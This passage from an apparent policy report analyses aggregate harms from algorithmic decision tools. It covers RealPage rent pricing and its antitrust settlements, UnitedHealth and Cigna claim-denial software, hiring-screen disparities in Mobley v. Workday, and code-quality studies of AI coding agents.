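Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised the markup by an average of $25 a month per apartment in 2019. They apply this to 4.2 million apartments nationwide and get about $1.5 billion a year, although multiplying those figures gives $1.26 billion. On a rent of $1,800 a month, $25 is 1.4 percent.

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave a much higher estimate: coordination cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023. If a tenth of the country's 46 million rented homes had the software, that is about $70 a month for each. The estimate leaves out any benefit from more responsive rents.

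It also assumes that coordination took place, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim tested for it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) explains that the economists took two elasticities from the 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. An elasticity is the percentage by which demand falls when rents rise by 1 percent. It was 4.79 for a typical building raising its rent alone. It was lower, at 1.93, for all the buildings raising their rents together, because renters then have fewer places to go. The economists assumed that a group of software users would face an elasticity between the two, depending on the group's share of the market.

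The 2026 version of the paper has lower elasticities, 3.26 and 1.30, and a textbook formula shows how sensitive the result is to them. A firm facing an elasticity *ε* (epsilon) maximizes profit by charging its marginal cost times *ε*/(*ε* − 1). If a quarter of the market coordinates, the formula implies rents 4.9 percent higher than without coordination using the 2024 elasticities, and 8.5 percent higher using the 2026 ones. Yet Calder-Wang and Kim's full model, which uses the 2026 elasticities, gives only $25. The council also acknowledged that its elasticities stay the same however high rents go. The $3.8 billion is therefore a rough indication of scale and a weaker estimate than the $25.

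Both figures cover only part of the dispute. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019, before RealPage introduced AI Revenue Management, and nobody has yet used their study design to test how the newer product affected rents.

### Why one landlord could not have found the effect

The gain from pricing as a group depends on where renters go when one building becomes too expensive. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that 21 percent of them move to another building in the study and 79 percent to rentals outside the study. At an elasticity of 3.26, a landlord that maximizes its own profit earns a margin of about 31 percent, or $552 on a rent of $1,800, and loses all of it when a renter leaves. A group of landlords loses less, because some of those renters sign a lease with another member.

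Suppose all software users in an area have the same product, and renters who stay among the study's buildings spread out in proportion to the number of apartments. The group then keeps the following part of the $552:

| Share of apartments with the software | Departing renters who move to another user | Margin kept by the group per departing renter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 percent | 0.6 percent | $3 |
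| 32 percent | 6.7 percent | $37 |
| 69 percent | 14.5 percent | $80 |

The software's average share in the ten cities was 32 percent in 2019, but its share was below 2.8 percent in about one local market in twenty and above 69 percent in another one in twenty. The higher the dollar amounts, the more a group gains by raising rents, though the amounts are not themselves rent increases. Even with a 69 percent share, the group recovers less than a sixth of its loss, which helps explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is small. According to the PYMNTS article, another reason is that nearby buildings that are almost full have little room for renters who leave, so they gain less when a competitor raises rents.

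A landlord auditing its own rents could find identical buildings, recommendations and staff overrides in all three of these markets. The markets differ in how many competitors use the same software, which the landlord's files don't show. Its rents may also look normal compared with those of nearby buildings, because the neighbours' rents have gone up too. An experiment like the car parts retailer's, with the software switched off in half of the landlord's buildings, would show how the recommendations affect its own profit while its competitors carry on as before, but not what rents would be if nobody had the software.

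RealPage was better placed to see the software's wider effects. According to the complaint, one of its executives compared YieldStar buildings with their peers in 2020 and found that the two groups' trends had become "eerily similar", which he took as a sign that the software was raising the whole market.

The number of recommendations behind such an effect is large, though the complaint doesn't give it. RealPage's market surveys cover about 11 million apartments in 52,000 properties, an average of roughly 210 per property. If properties with AI Revenue Management or YieldStar are the same size on average, their 3 million apartments are in about 14,200 properties. If each property has 10 floor plans, which is a guess, and the software makes one recommendation per floor plan every day, it makes about 142,000 recommendations a day, or 52 million a year. The daily number would be 71,000 with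 5 floor plans per property and 284,000 with 20. These figures leave out LRO, recommendations for renewals and the separate prices for each apartment.

If Calder-Wang and Kim's figure of $25 a month applied to all 3 million apartments, renters would pay an extra $900 million a year. But in any one of the day's 142,000 recommendations, the effect would be a rent of $1,825 instead of $1,800.

### The antitrust case

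American law lets a landlord charge as much as it can get, but section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. The department claimed that landlords had made two kinds of unlawful agreement through RealPage, one to share confidential data for use in each other's recommendations and another to use the software as RealPage designed it, which aligned their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent software, where the company estimated its own share to be at least 80 percent.

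The complaint quotes people who seem to have understood the overall effect well. A RealPage vice president thought there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing in a way that kept the industry down. A landlord who liked the product because it used other subscribers' data called this "classic price fixing". In 2018, RealPage told clients in its LRO training slides that it couldn't use competing LRO users' rents to update theirs, because that could be illegal collusion. The department's lawyers chose these quotations from many documents, and RealPage never answered them at a trial. But if the quotations are representative, the people involved wanted the overall effect, and the small daily recommendations were a way to achieve it.

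The complaint also describes landlords coordinating without the recommendations. In September 2020 the head of revenue management at Camden, a large landlord, asked his counterpart at Greystar about renewal increases. She told him what Greystar had achieved in August and how it planned to price in the next quarter. He asked LivCor, another competitor, similar questions, and Camden then raised its limit on renewal increases to match LivCor's gains. Executives at competing landlords also discussed pricing on group video calls, one of which had more than 100 participants.

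If these contacts raised rents, the software was not responsible for the whole increase. Calder-Wang and Kim found that only users of the same product affected each other. This seems to favour the software as the cause, since landlords can email a competitor whichever product it uses. But the pattern could come partly from user meetings, because RealPage held separate ones for LRO and for its other products, and the department alleges that landlords discussed pricing at such meetings.

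The landlords' freedom to refuse recommendations helped somewhat in court. Courts treat a plain agreement to fix prices as illegal whether or not it did any harm. For less clear arrangements they apply the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) reports that the court in the RealPage case chose the rule of reason. The court accepted that competitors had coordinated on pricing, but considered the conspiracy imperfect because landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, had left only part of their pricing to the algorithm and were not forced to follow its recommendations. It also noted that algorithmic pricing was new. Other courts have taken a different view of similar claims.

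Landlords could override the recommendations, which made the case harder to prove but didn't prevent it. The department's theory didn't require landlords to accept every recommendation, because an agreement to share data and start from the same recommended price can restrain competition even if the final prices differ.

### The settlements

The Department of Justice filed its proposed settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025, and the court approved it in May 2026. It addresses the one-way features individually:

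| Feature | As the department described it | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Floor and ceiling | Recommendations can exceed the peers' highest rent but not go below their lowest | The landlord can allow recommendations to go as far below the floor as above the ceiling |
| Governor | Passes on increases and holds back decreases | Equal percentage limits in both directions, set by the landlord |
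| Revenue protection | Lowers the target number of leases | No lowering of the target, except for rounding |
| Sold-out mode | Jumps to the peers' highest rent | Uses only the building's own data |
| Auto-accept | Comes with default limits | The landlord has to set the limits |

The rules on data are probably more important. RealPage may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to calculate a recommendation, with narrow exceptions. One is for buildings with less than two years of their own records. If the owner of such a building has no comparable one, RealPage may use data from another owner's building, but only one outside the metropolitan area, and it may not use the same data for two competing buildings.

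RealPage may still train its models on competitors' data that are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease. It may use rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. Its existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new ones can't distinguish areas within the country at all. These limits are meant to let RealPage learn how renters behave in general without learning what a nearby competitor is charging.

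The settlement doesn't require lease-expiration pricing to also offer discounts. But the software can no longer consider when competitors' leases end, so this pricing is now closer to a single landlord's ordinary effort to avoid too many vacancies in the same month.

RealPage also has to stop its market surveys and keep discussions of pricing strategy out of its user meetings. A monitor paid by RealPage can inspect the company's code for three years, and the department may extend this by up to 18 months. The settlement lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

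No term of the settlement limits how many competing landlords in an area can use the software. They may still receive recommendations from the same models, with public asking rents as an input. If the effect Calder-Wang and Kim found came from the nonpublic data or the one-way rules, the settlement should remove most of it. If similar models would lead competitors to similar rents anyway, some of the effect could remain. Repeating their neighbourhood comparison with rents from after the changes would help distinguish these possibilities.

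The landlords made separate deals. Cortland, one of the six the department had sued along with RealPage, settled in January 2025. It had to either stop using RealPage's software and similar products from other vendors or accept a compliance monitor. It also had to stop sharing sensitive data with other landlords and help the department with the rest of the case.

Class-action settlements with renters total about $360 million and have received the court's final approval. That is less than a tenth of what the White House economists estimated coordination cost renters in 2023 alone. At $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments, the cost would be about $1.26 billion a year, and the settlements would equal a little under a third of that. Defendants also settle to avoid the risk and expense of a trial, so the payments don't measure the harm. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and no court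 has decided whether they broke the law. By its own terms, the federal settlement with RealPage is not evidence or an admission of anything, and renters who sue separately can't use it as proof.

The settlement leaves states and cities free to set stricter rules on the use of nonpublic data. In 2025 New York prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords to recommend prices. California passed a broader law, in force since January 2026, that covers pricing algorithms that competitors share in any industry. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and forbids coercing another business into adopting the recommended price.

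## Insurance claims and job applications: patterns no single case shows

When Zillow overpaid for a house, the file for that house contained the price. Some harms, however, are visible only across many decisions. A health insurer that used to deny 1 percent of requests for nursing care may begin to deny 13 percent, or hiring software may advance applicants from one group less often than applicants from another. A reviewer who reads one denial can judge whether it is defensible, but not whether the insurer is denying too many requests.

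### nH Predict at UnitedHealth

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and older. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer keeps more if it pays for less care. An insurer can save a lot on care after a hospital stay. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives average costs under traditional Medicare in 2022. A stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, cost about $14,650, while 30 days of home health visits cost $1,907.

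UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, manages this care through a subsidiary called naviHealth. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long she will stay in the facility, how much therapy she will need and where she will probably go afterwards. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff use these estimates. A care coordinator, often a nurse or physical therapist, uses them to help choose when to check whether the patient still needs the facility. On that date, the coordinator either extends coverage or refers the case to a medical director. Only medical directors, who are doctors, can deny coverage. About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors.

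UnitedHealth says that these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. On this account, the software recommends when to review a patient's coverage, and a doctor decides whether it should end. But the timing of reviews can also affect how many patients lose coverage. Suppose each review has a 10 percent chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage. A patient reviewed three times during her recovery would have about a 27 percent chance of wrongly losing it (1 − 0.9³), compared with 10 percent for a patient reviewed once, even if the doctors are equally careful every time.

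The subcommittee describes a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019. nH Predict estimated that the patient would need 16.6 days of care, and according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. This case alone is weak evidence that staff followed the estimate, because an accurate estimate would also fall close to the day the patient stopped needing the facility. But recoveries vary, so if coverage ended close to the estimate for nearly all of thousands of patients, staff would probably be following the estimates.

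Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, a margin of about four hours for a prediction of 16.6 days. If the report is right, the managers were using the software to enforce a total, and the coordinators had little real freedom to depart from its predictions. UnitedHealth disputes that the tool decides coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that bought naviHealth in 2020, told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is a guide to what help a patient may need.

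### How much of the rise could nH Predict explain?

The subcommittee obtained figures on prior authorization, where a doctor or hospital has to get the insurer's approval before the patient enters a facility. UnitedHealth's denials rose for all three types of facility. The last column multiplies requests by denial rates to give the approximate number of additional denials:

| Facility | Requests, 2019 | Denied | Requests, 2022 | Denied | Additional denials |
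|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 215,469 | 1.4% | 272,687 | 12.6% | 31,300 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 34,476 | 43.6% | 46,395 | 71.4% | 18,100 |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 7,802 | 53.7% | 8,393 | 83.7% | 2,800 |

The combined denial rate for these facilities rose from 8.7 to 22.7 percent. Yet UnitedHealth's denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. Regulators received only that overall rate, so they couldn't see the increase in their data either.

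The facility types suggest that nH Predict did not cause the whole rise in denials. UnitedHealth stated under oath that naviHealth does not use the software for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) accepted this because the plaintiffs had no evidence against it. These facilities account for about 40 percent of the additional denials. nH Predict could therefore have caused at most the other 60 percent, and UnitedHealth would put the software's share at zero. The company says that its doctors never relied on the software to deny an admission, although coordinators used it when reviewing admissions until May 2023.

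A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 is some evidence against the company's account. It described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the software decided admissions.

Humana, another large insurer, has also contracted with naviHealth since 2017. Its denial rate for skilled nursing fell from 7.1 percent in 2019 to 6.3 percent in 2022. If the vendor's software raised denials wherever an insurer used it, Humana's rate should have stayed high or risen, so UnitedHealth's own choices probably mattered a good deal. The comparison is loose, because the subcommittee could not establish how far Humana used predictive software for denials. Patients are suing Humana too, and Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) acknowledges their allegation that it uses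 nH Predict in place of doctors. CVS, the third insurer in the investigation, denied 19.7 percent of skilled nursing requests in 2022, well above UnitedHealth's 12.6 percent. UnitedHealth's rate stands out because it rose so quickly from a very low starting point.

### Did the insurers want more denials?

UnitedHealth's managers knew that at least one of their tools increased denials. In early 2021 the company tested a different model, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to minutes from April, the test sped up reviews and led to "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

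Clinicians still made the final decisions in that test, so the rise is a rough measure of the software's influence on them. According to the meeting minutes, the rise came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the additional denials were corrections. But the committee approved the model knowing it would increase total denials. At the April meeting, members also learned that a separate tool, which points reviewers to the relevant evidence, saved six to ten minutes per request. When they asked whether it could bias reviewers, they were told that the doctor or nurse on each case was responsible for checking the evidence, which protects individual cases but doesn't control the overall denial rate.

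At its 2019 denial rate, UnitedHealth would have denied about 3,800 skilled nursing requests in 2022 instead of 34,400. If each of the 30,500 extra denials had replaced a nursing stay with a month of care at home, UnitedHealth would have saved about $390 million at traditional Medicare's average costs. The true figure was probably lower, since patients won some appeals and insurers negotiate their own prices.

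CVS's documents are more explicit. The company estimated in 2022 that 225,000 denials of inpatient admissions had saved it $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. It had also put aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". CVS says its software could not issue final denials. Even so, a firm that calculates the savings from denials and keeps a process because of those savings has chosen the overall result. The software may have helped produce that result, but its recommendations can't be said to have steered CVS into an outcome it did not want.

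### What reversed denials can tell us

InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* repeats an allegation by patients and families suing UnitedHealth that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent. They base this figure on the share of appealed denials that the company or a judge reversed, and they also say that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. So of every 1,000 denials, about two are appealed and fewer than two are reversed, while nobody has checked the other 998. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 998 could be much lower. But those denials could still include many mistakes, because someone leaving hospital after a stroke may not have the strength to fight an insurer.

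A sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, avoids this problem. In a 2022 review of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, insurers wrongly denied 84,812 requests that year. The review covered many insurers and types of care, so it doesn't give an error rate for nH Predict, but it shows why a 90 percent reversal rate on appeal can't be used as one.

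In January 2023 an internal UnitedHealth group also noted "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for care after hospital stays, and discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to be appealed. One employee described the aim as making the correct decision earlier. The subcommittee worries that the company would then correct the denials patients were likely to contest and leave other wrongful denials in place. Its reversal rate would fall, and anyone who judged the process by appeals would think it had improved.

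### The case against UnitedHealth

The families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern UnitedHealth's promise, in its contracts with members, that clinical staff and physicians will make coverage decisions. The court therefore has to decide who made the decisions, not whether a 12.6 percent denial rate is too high. UnitedHealth could win or lose regardless of how many denials were medically correct.

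The rate still matters as evidence. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to January 2017, because a change in its practices after it adopted nH Predict could support the families' claims. The order covers records of how the company evaluated and paid the relevant staff, its projected savings from buying naviHealth, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. It does not cover the software's code or data. The pay records could help test STAT's report about the 1 percent target.

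The case has not reached trial. According to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict, and one measure of damages they propose is how much members overpaid for their insurance. That would let them calculate part of the harm without deciding which denials were wrong. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all the allegations. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had given the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, and Georgetown Law's list of filings shows a further scheduling order on 18 September.

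### PxDx at Cigna

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is much simpler than nH Predict. It checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list for the test or treatment. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for denial, and a Cigna doctor signs off on such denials in batches. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

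A doctor can't read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so accepting the recommendation here hardly involved a review. Cigna replied that PxDx sorts claims for common, inexpensive tests and has nothing to do with artificial intelligence. It added that patients have already been treated by the time PxDx sorts their claims, so no one goes without care. Those patients may still have to pay for the treatment. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna also said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

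ProPublica's documents also suggest that Cigna knew the total in advance. When Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list, it estimated that PxDx would deny about 17,800 claims a year that the company had previously paid, saving $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, which few patients would think worth a long dispute, and Cigna expected only about 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If these documents are representative, Cigna's managers made the large decision when they added a procedure to the list, and the thousands of denials carried out that decision rather than steering the company into it. The doctors' signatures made each denial look like a separate medical judgement.

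In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), patients suing Cigna in California allege that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims without meaningful medical review. Cigna argued that the patients had no facts to show an illegal scheme, InsuranceNewsNet reported in *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

The patients had trouble showing that PxDx had affected them. Judge Dale Drozd ruled that three of them could not sue over it, after Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A patient knows that Cigna refused to pay, but the information about which process led to the refusal is in Cigna's records. Six people were suing in May 2025. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, and the *Joint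 Stipulation* (2026) that dismissed his claims names two remaining plaintiffs and calls the class they hope to represent "putative", so the court had not yet approved one. Later that month, the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) asking for more time.

### A disparity in hiring

A hiring process can advance an acceptable share of applicants overall and still treat two groups differently. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups apply for similar jobs, and screening software advances 10 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.70. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, which means that the process puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

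At the first group's rate, another 300 people from the second group would have advanced. But the software rejected 9,300 people from that group, and nothing identifies which 300 those are. Each rejected applicant may have lacked a skill or had less experience than someone who advanced, so an employer could defend any of these rejections. A reviewer who picks one rejection at random has about a 3 percent chance of finding one of the 300.

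A small shared error in the scores is enough to produce this disparity. If both groups' scores follow the same bell curve and the software advances everyone above a fixed cutoff, lowering the second group's scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation reduces its rate from 10 to 7 percent. The effect depends on how selective the employer is:

| Share of the first group that advances | Share of the second group | Ratio |
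|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 42.3 percent | 0.85 |
| 10 percent | 7.0 percent | 0.70 |
| 1 percent | 0.6 percent | 0.59 |

The same software would meet the four-fifths guideline at an employer that advances half its applicants and fail it at one that advances a tenth. Two screening steps that each meet the guideline can also fail it when combined, since two ratios of 0.85 multiply to 0.72.

A single employer may not have enough applicants to find the problem. With 100 people in each group, the rates above mean that 10 advance from one and 7 from the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The same difference in rates becomes statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level with roughly 660 applicants per group. The vendor, which may process applications for hundreds of employers, could find the problem much sooner.

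A low ratio doesn't show that the software made matters worse. Human recruiters might have produced a ratio of 0.60, in which case the software would have been an improvement. A low ratio also doesn't settle the legal question, because an employer can try to show that the criteria are necessary for the job.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform to collect and process applications, and had been rejected every time. Mobley alleges that the platform's tools score, rank or screen out applicants in ways that disadvantage people who are older, Black or disabled. One tool compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting. He received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying,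 which suggests that no person had read the application.

Workday replies that its customers make the hiring decisions and control how they use its tools. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acts as the employers' agent. She reasoned that, if his account is right, the software recommends some candidates and rejects others, so employers have handed over part of a traditional hiring task. Workday stayed in the case even though employers can override its recommendations.

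In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its tools had not recommended. Workday objected that these people differed too much in their qualifications and in the jobs they wanted. The judge thought they shared the central question of whether the recommendation system put older applicants at a disadvantage. In July 2025 she extended the group to applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday had acquired. These preliminary rulings did not decide whether the tools discriminate, and Workday can still ask the court to break up the group after the two sides have exchanged evidence.

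Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. That total includes applicants under 40, applicants whom a recruiter turned down personally, and applicants to employers that did not use the disputed features, so it is not a count of rejections by AI. No public figures compare advancement rates for older and younger applicants, so the four-fifths calculation cannot yet be done for Workday. The 1978 guidelines also don't formally apply to age discrimination, though a court could still consider the same kind of ratio.

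Employers wanted software that would reject most applicants, because they cannot interview everyone. But the age claim is about disparate impact, which does not require proof that anyone wanted older people to do worse. If the evidence shows such a disparity, this would be a better example of steering than either insurance case, because the employers' rejections would have added up to a result they had not sought and had legal reasons to avoid.

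### One vendor for many employers

A rejected applicant can usually try elsewhere, but that helps less if the other employers use the same model. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20 percent of them:

| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected by each employer | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong rejections in total | 2,000 | 2,000 |
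| People wrongly rejected at least once | 893 | 200 |
| People wrongly rejected by all ten | almost none | 200 |

Each employer's records would look the same in both columns of the table because each employer, like the landlords who used RealPage, sees only its own part of the pattern. With a shared model, about 700 fewer people receive a wrong rejection, so the objection to it must be that it concentrates the harm on the same people.

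In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that one employer's arbitrary decision usually does not wrong the applicant, because employers owe nobody a perfectly reasoned choice and other jobs remain open. But when employers across much of the job market use the same arbitrary criterion, it can shut a person out of most of the opportunities in her field. In their view, each rejection can then be part of a wrong, even if it would be acceptable alone.

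Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), show that employers can also lose from "monoculture", their term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their model, two employers hire in turn from the same candidates. If both use the same ranking and the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, so the ranking's mistakes can affect both choices. A separate ranking would give the second employer an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

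Suppose two employers hire in turn from three candidates, using rankings that become half as likely with each pair of candidates they put in the wrong order. If the employers share one ranking, the second employer hires the weakest candidate 28.6 percent of the time. If it uses a separate ranking of the same accuracy, this falls to 25.9 percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an algorithm can be accurate enough for each employer to prefer it to human judgement, whatever the other does, and yet leave the two with worse hires in total than if both had relied on people. The gain from a much more accurate algorithm would outweigh this loss, so the result is a reason for caution about modest improvements in accuracy, not an argument against all shared software.

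In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg model a market in which many employers and applicants choose one another. Under fairly general conditions, employers that share an algorithm hire weaker applicants than employers that evaluate applicants independently. But more of the people hired get their first choice, and applying to many employers gives less of an advantage. When employers evaluate independently, each extra application is another chance that a random mistake will favour the applicant, and a shared algorithm removes most of those chances.

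Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues measured whether real systems fail the same people by comparing the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. If three systems each fail 20 percent of people and their errors are independent, all three will fail the same 0.8 percent. If all three fail the same 5 percent instead, that is about six times the expected share. Their *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that training models on the same data reliably made such shared failures more common. Building them on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects.

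This measure also shows why Mobley's 100 rejections are weak evidence by themselves. If an applicant has a 7 percent chance of advancing each time and the outcomes are independent, the chance of 100 rejections in a row is about 7 in 10,000. Among a million people who each apply 100 times, about 700 would be rejected every time by chance alone. Others would be rejected every time because they kept applying for jobs that did not suit them. To detect monoculture, researchers would need records from many employers, so they could compare the number of qualified people rejected everywhere with the number expected if each employer judged separately.

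Errors may not be independent even when firms use different vendors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a test of résumé screening. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar mistakes, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. If employers all switch to the best models available, their screening decisions could become more alike even as each employer's accuracy improves.

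## Code suggestions accepted in bulk

Code that a firm accepts stays in its product and developers write later code on top of it, whereas a rent lasts only until the next lease. AI now produces much of this code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) cites Google's report that AI generates 75 percent of its new code. A firm can accept thousands of changes a month, so small flaws that nobody removes could add up, much as Zillow's overpayments did.

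### From suggestion to merged change

The first AI coding assistants worked like autocomplete on a phone. The assistant suggested the next few lines, and the developer accepted them or kept typing. A developer can give a newer coding agent a whole task, such as fixing a login error, and the agent edits the files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the project's shared code.

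A colleague may then review the pull request and comment on it, ask for changes or approve it without comment. Once someone merges it, the changes become part of the shared code. If they cause problems, a developer can revert them to restore the earlier code or write a fix. Some firms also have AI systems review pull requests and approve some without a human, which is similar to a landlord's auto-accept setting.

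An agent's pull request is a recommendation, and the firm accepts it by merging. The baseline for judging the agent's code is the code the developer would otherwise have written, which would also have had flaws. For small tasks, the baseline may be no code at all, because the work would not have been worth the developer's time.

### How flaws persist

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) scanned code from 6,299 public projects before and after each of 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) that carried the name of an AI tool. They looked for known kinds of problem, and about 9 percent of the commits introduced at least one. Nearly 90 percent of the problems were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. A common one is code that catches and ignores every error, so that a later failure leaves no trace.

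In one of the more serious cases, the coding agent Devin used an undefined variable in a popular project, which crashed the program whenever that code ran. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. In another, from December 2024, Devin wrote a web request with no time limit, so the program could wait forever if the server never answered. The request was still in the project's latest version when the researchers checked.

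Overall, 22.7 percent of the problems the researchers tracked had survived. The AI tools removed slightly more existing code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about three security problems for every two they fixed. The study didn't compare these results with human commits, so people might have done no better. When the researchers checked a sample of the reported problems, about 14 percent were false alarms.

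Accepted suggestions can cause problems even when every line works. Suppose an assistant writes a new function for formatting dates in a project that already has one. A developer who later changes the date format has to find and change both. Complexity also makes the next change harder, because a developer has to understand more special cases before she can safely add another. And if ten other functions rely on a badly designed one, replacing it means checking all ten. Each change starts from code that includes the earlier mistakes.

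### Cursor in open-source projects

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) measured some of these drawbacks in 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. They dated each adoption by the project's first Cursor configuration file and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted it. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters. The result is Cursor's effect if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

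| Measure | Average effect of adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6 percent (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +28.6 percent |
| Warnings from a code scanner | +30.3 percent |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0 percent (not significant) |
| Complexity | +41.6 percent |

The projects added code faster for only about two months, while the warnings and complexity stayed high. Much of the increase in warnings and complexity came from having more code. In a second model that accounted for each project's size and growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9 percent. Volume also mattered in *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes by five coding agents. Some agents introduced more problems than others, but the differences largely disappeared after accounting for the size of the changes.

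The Cursor study also estimated how much complexity slows later work. Its coefficient implies that a project with twice the complexity adds 39 percent fewer lines in the next month (2<sup>−0.718</sup> ≈ 0.61). The paper gives 64.5 percent, apparently because the researchers calculated 2<sup>0.718</sup> instead. A 41.6 percent rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22 percent. That reduction is substantial, but too small to explain why the early gain in speed disappeared. The researchers suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

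The median project had three contributors, who could drop the tool whenever they liked. A firm may require its staff to keep using a tool they would otherwise drop, but it may also have compulsory reviews and dedicated testers to catch problems early. The data end in August 2025, before the release of much better models, and they measure warnings and complexity, not failures or money lost.

### A company that doubled its output

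A later study by some of the same researchers, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed the work of 802 developers at an unnamed, mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

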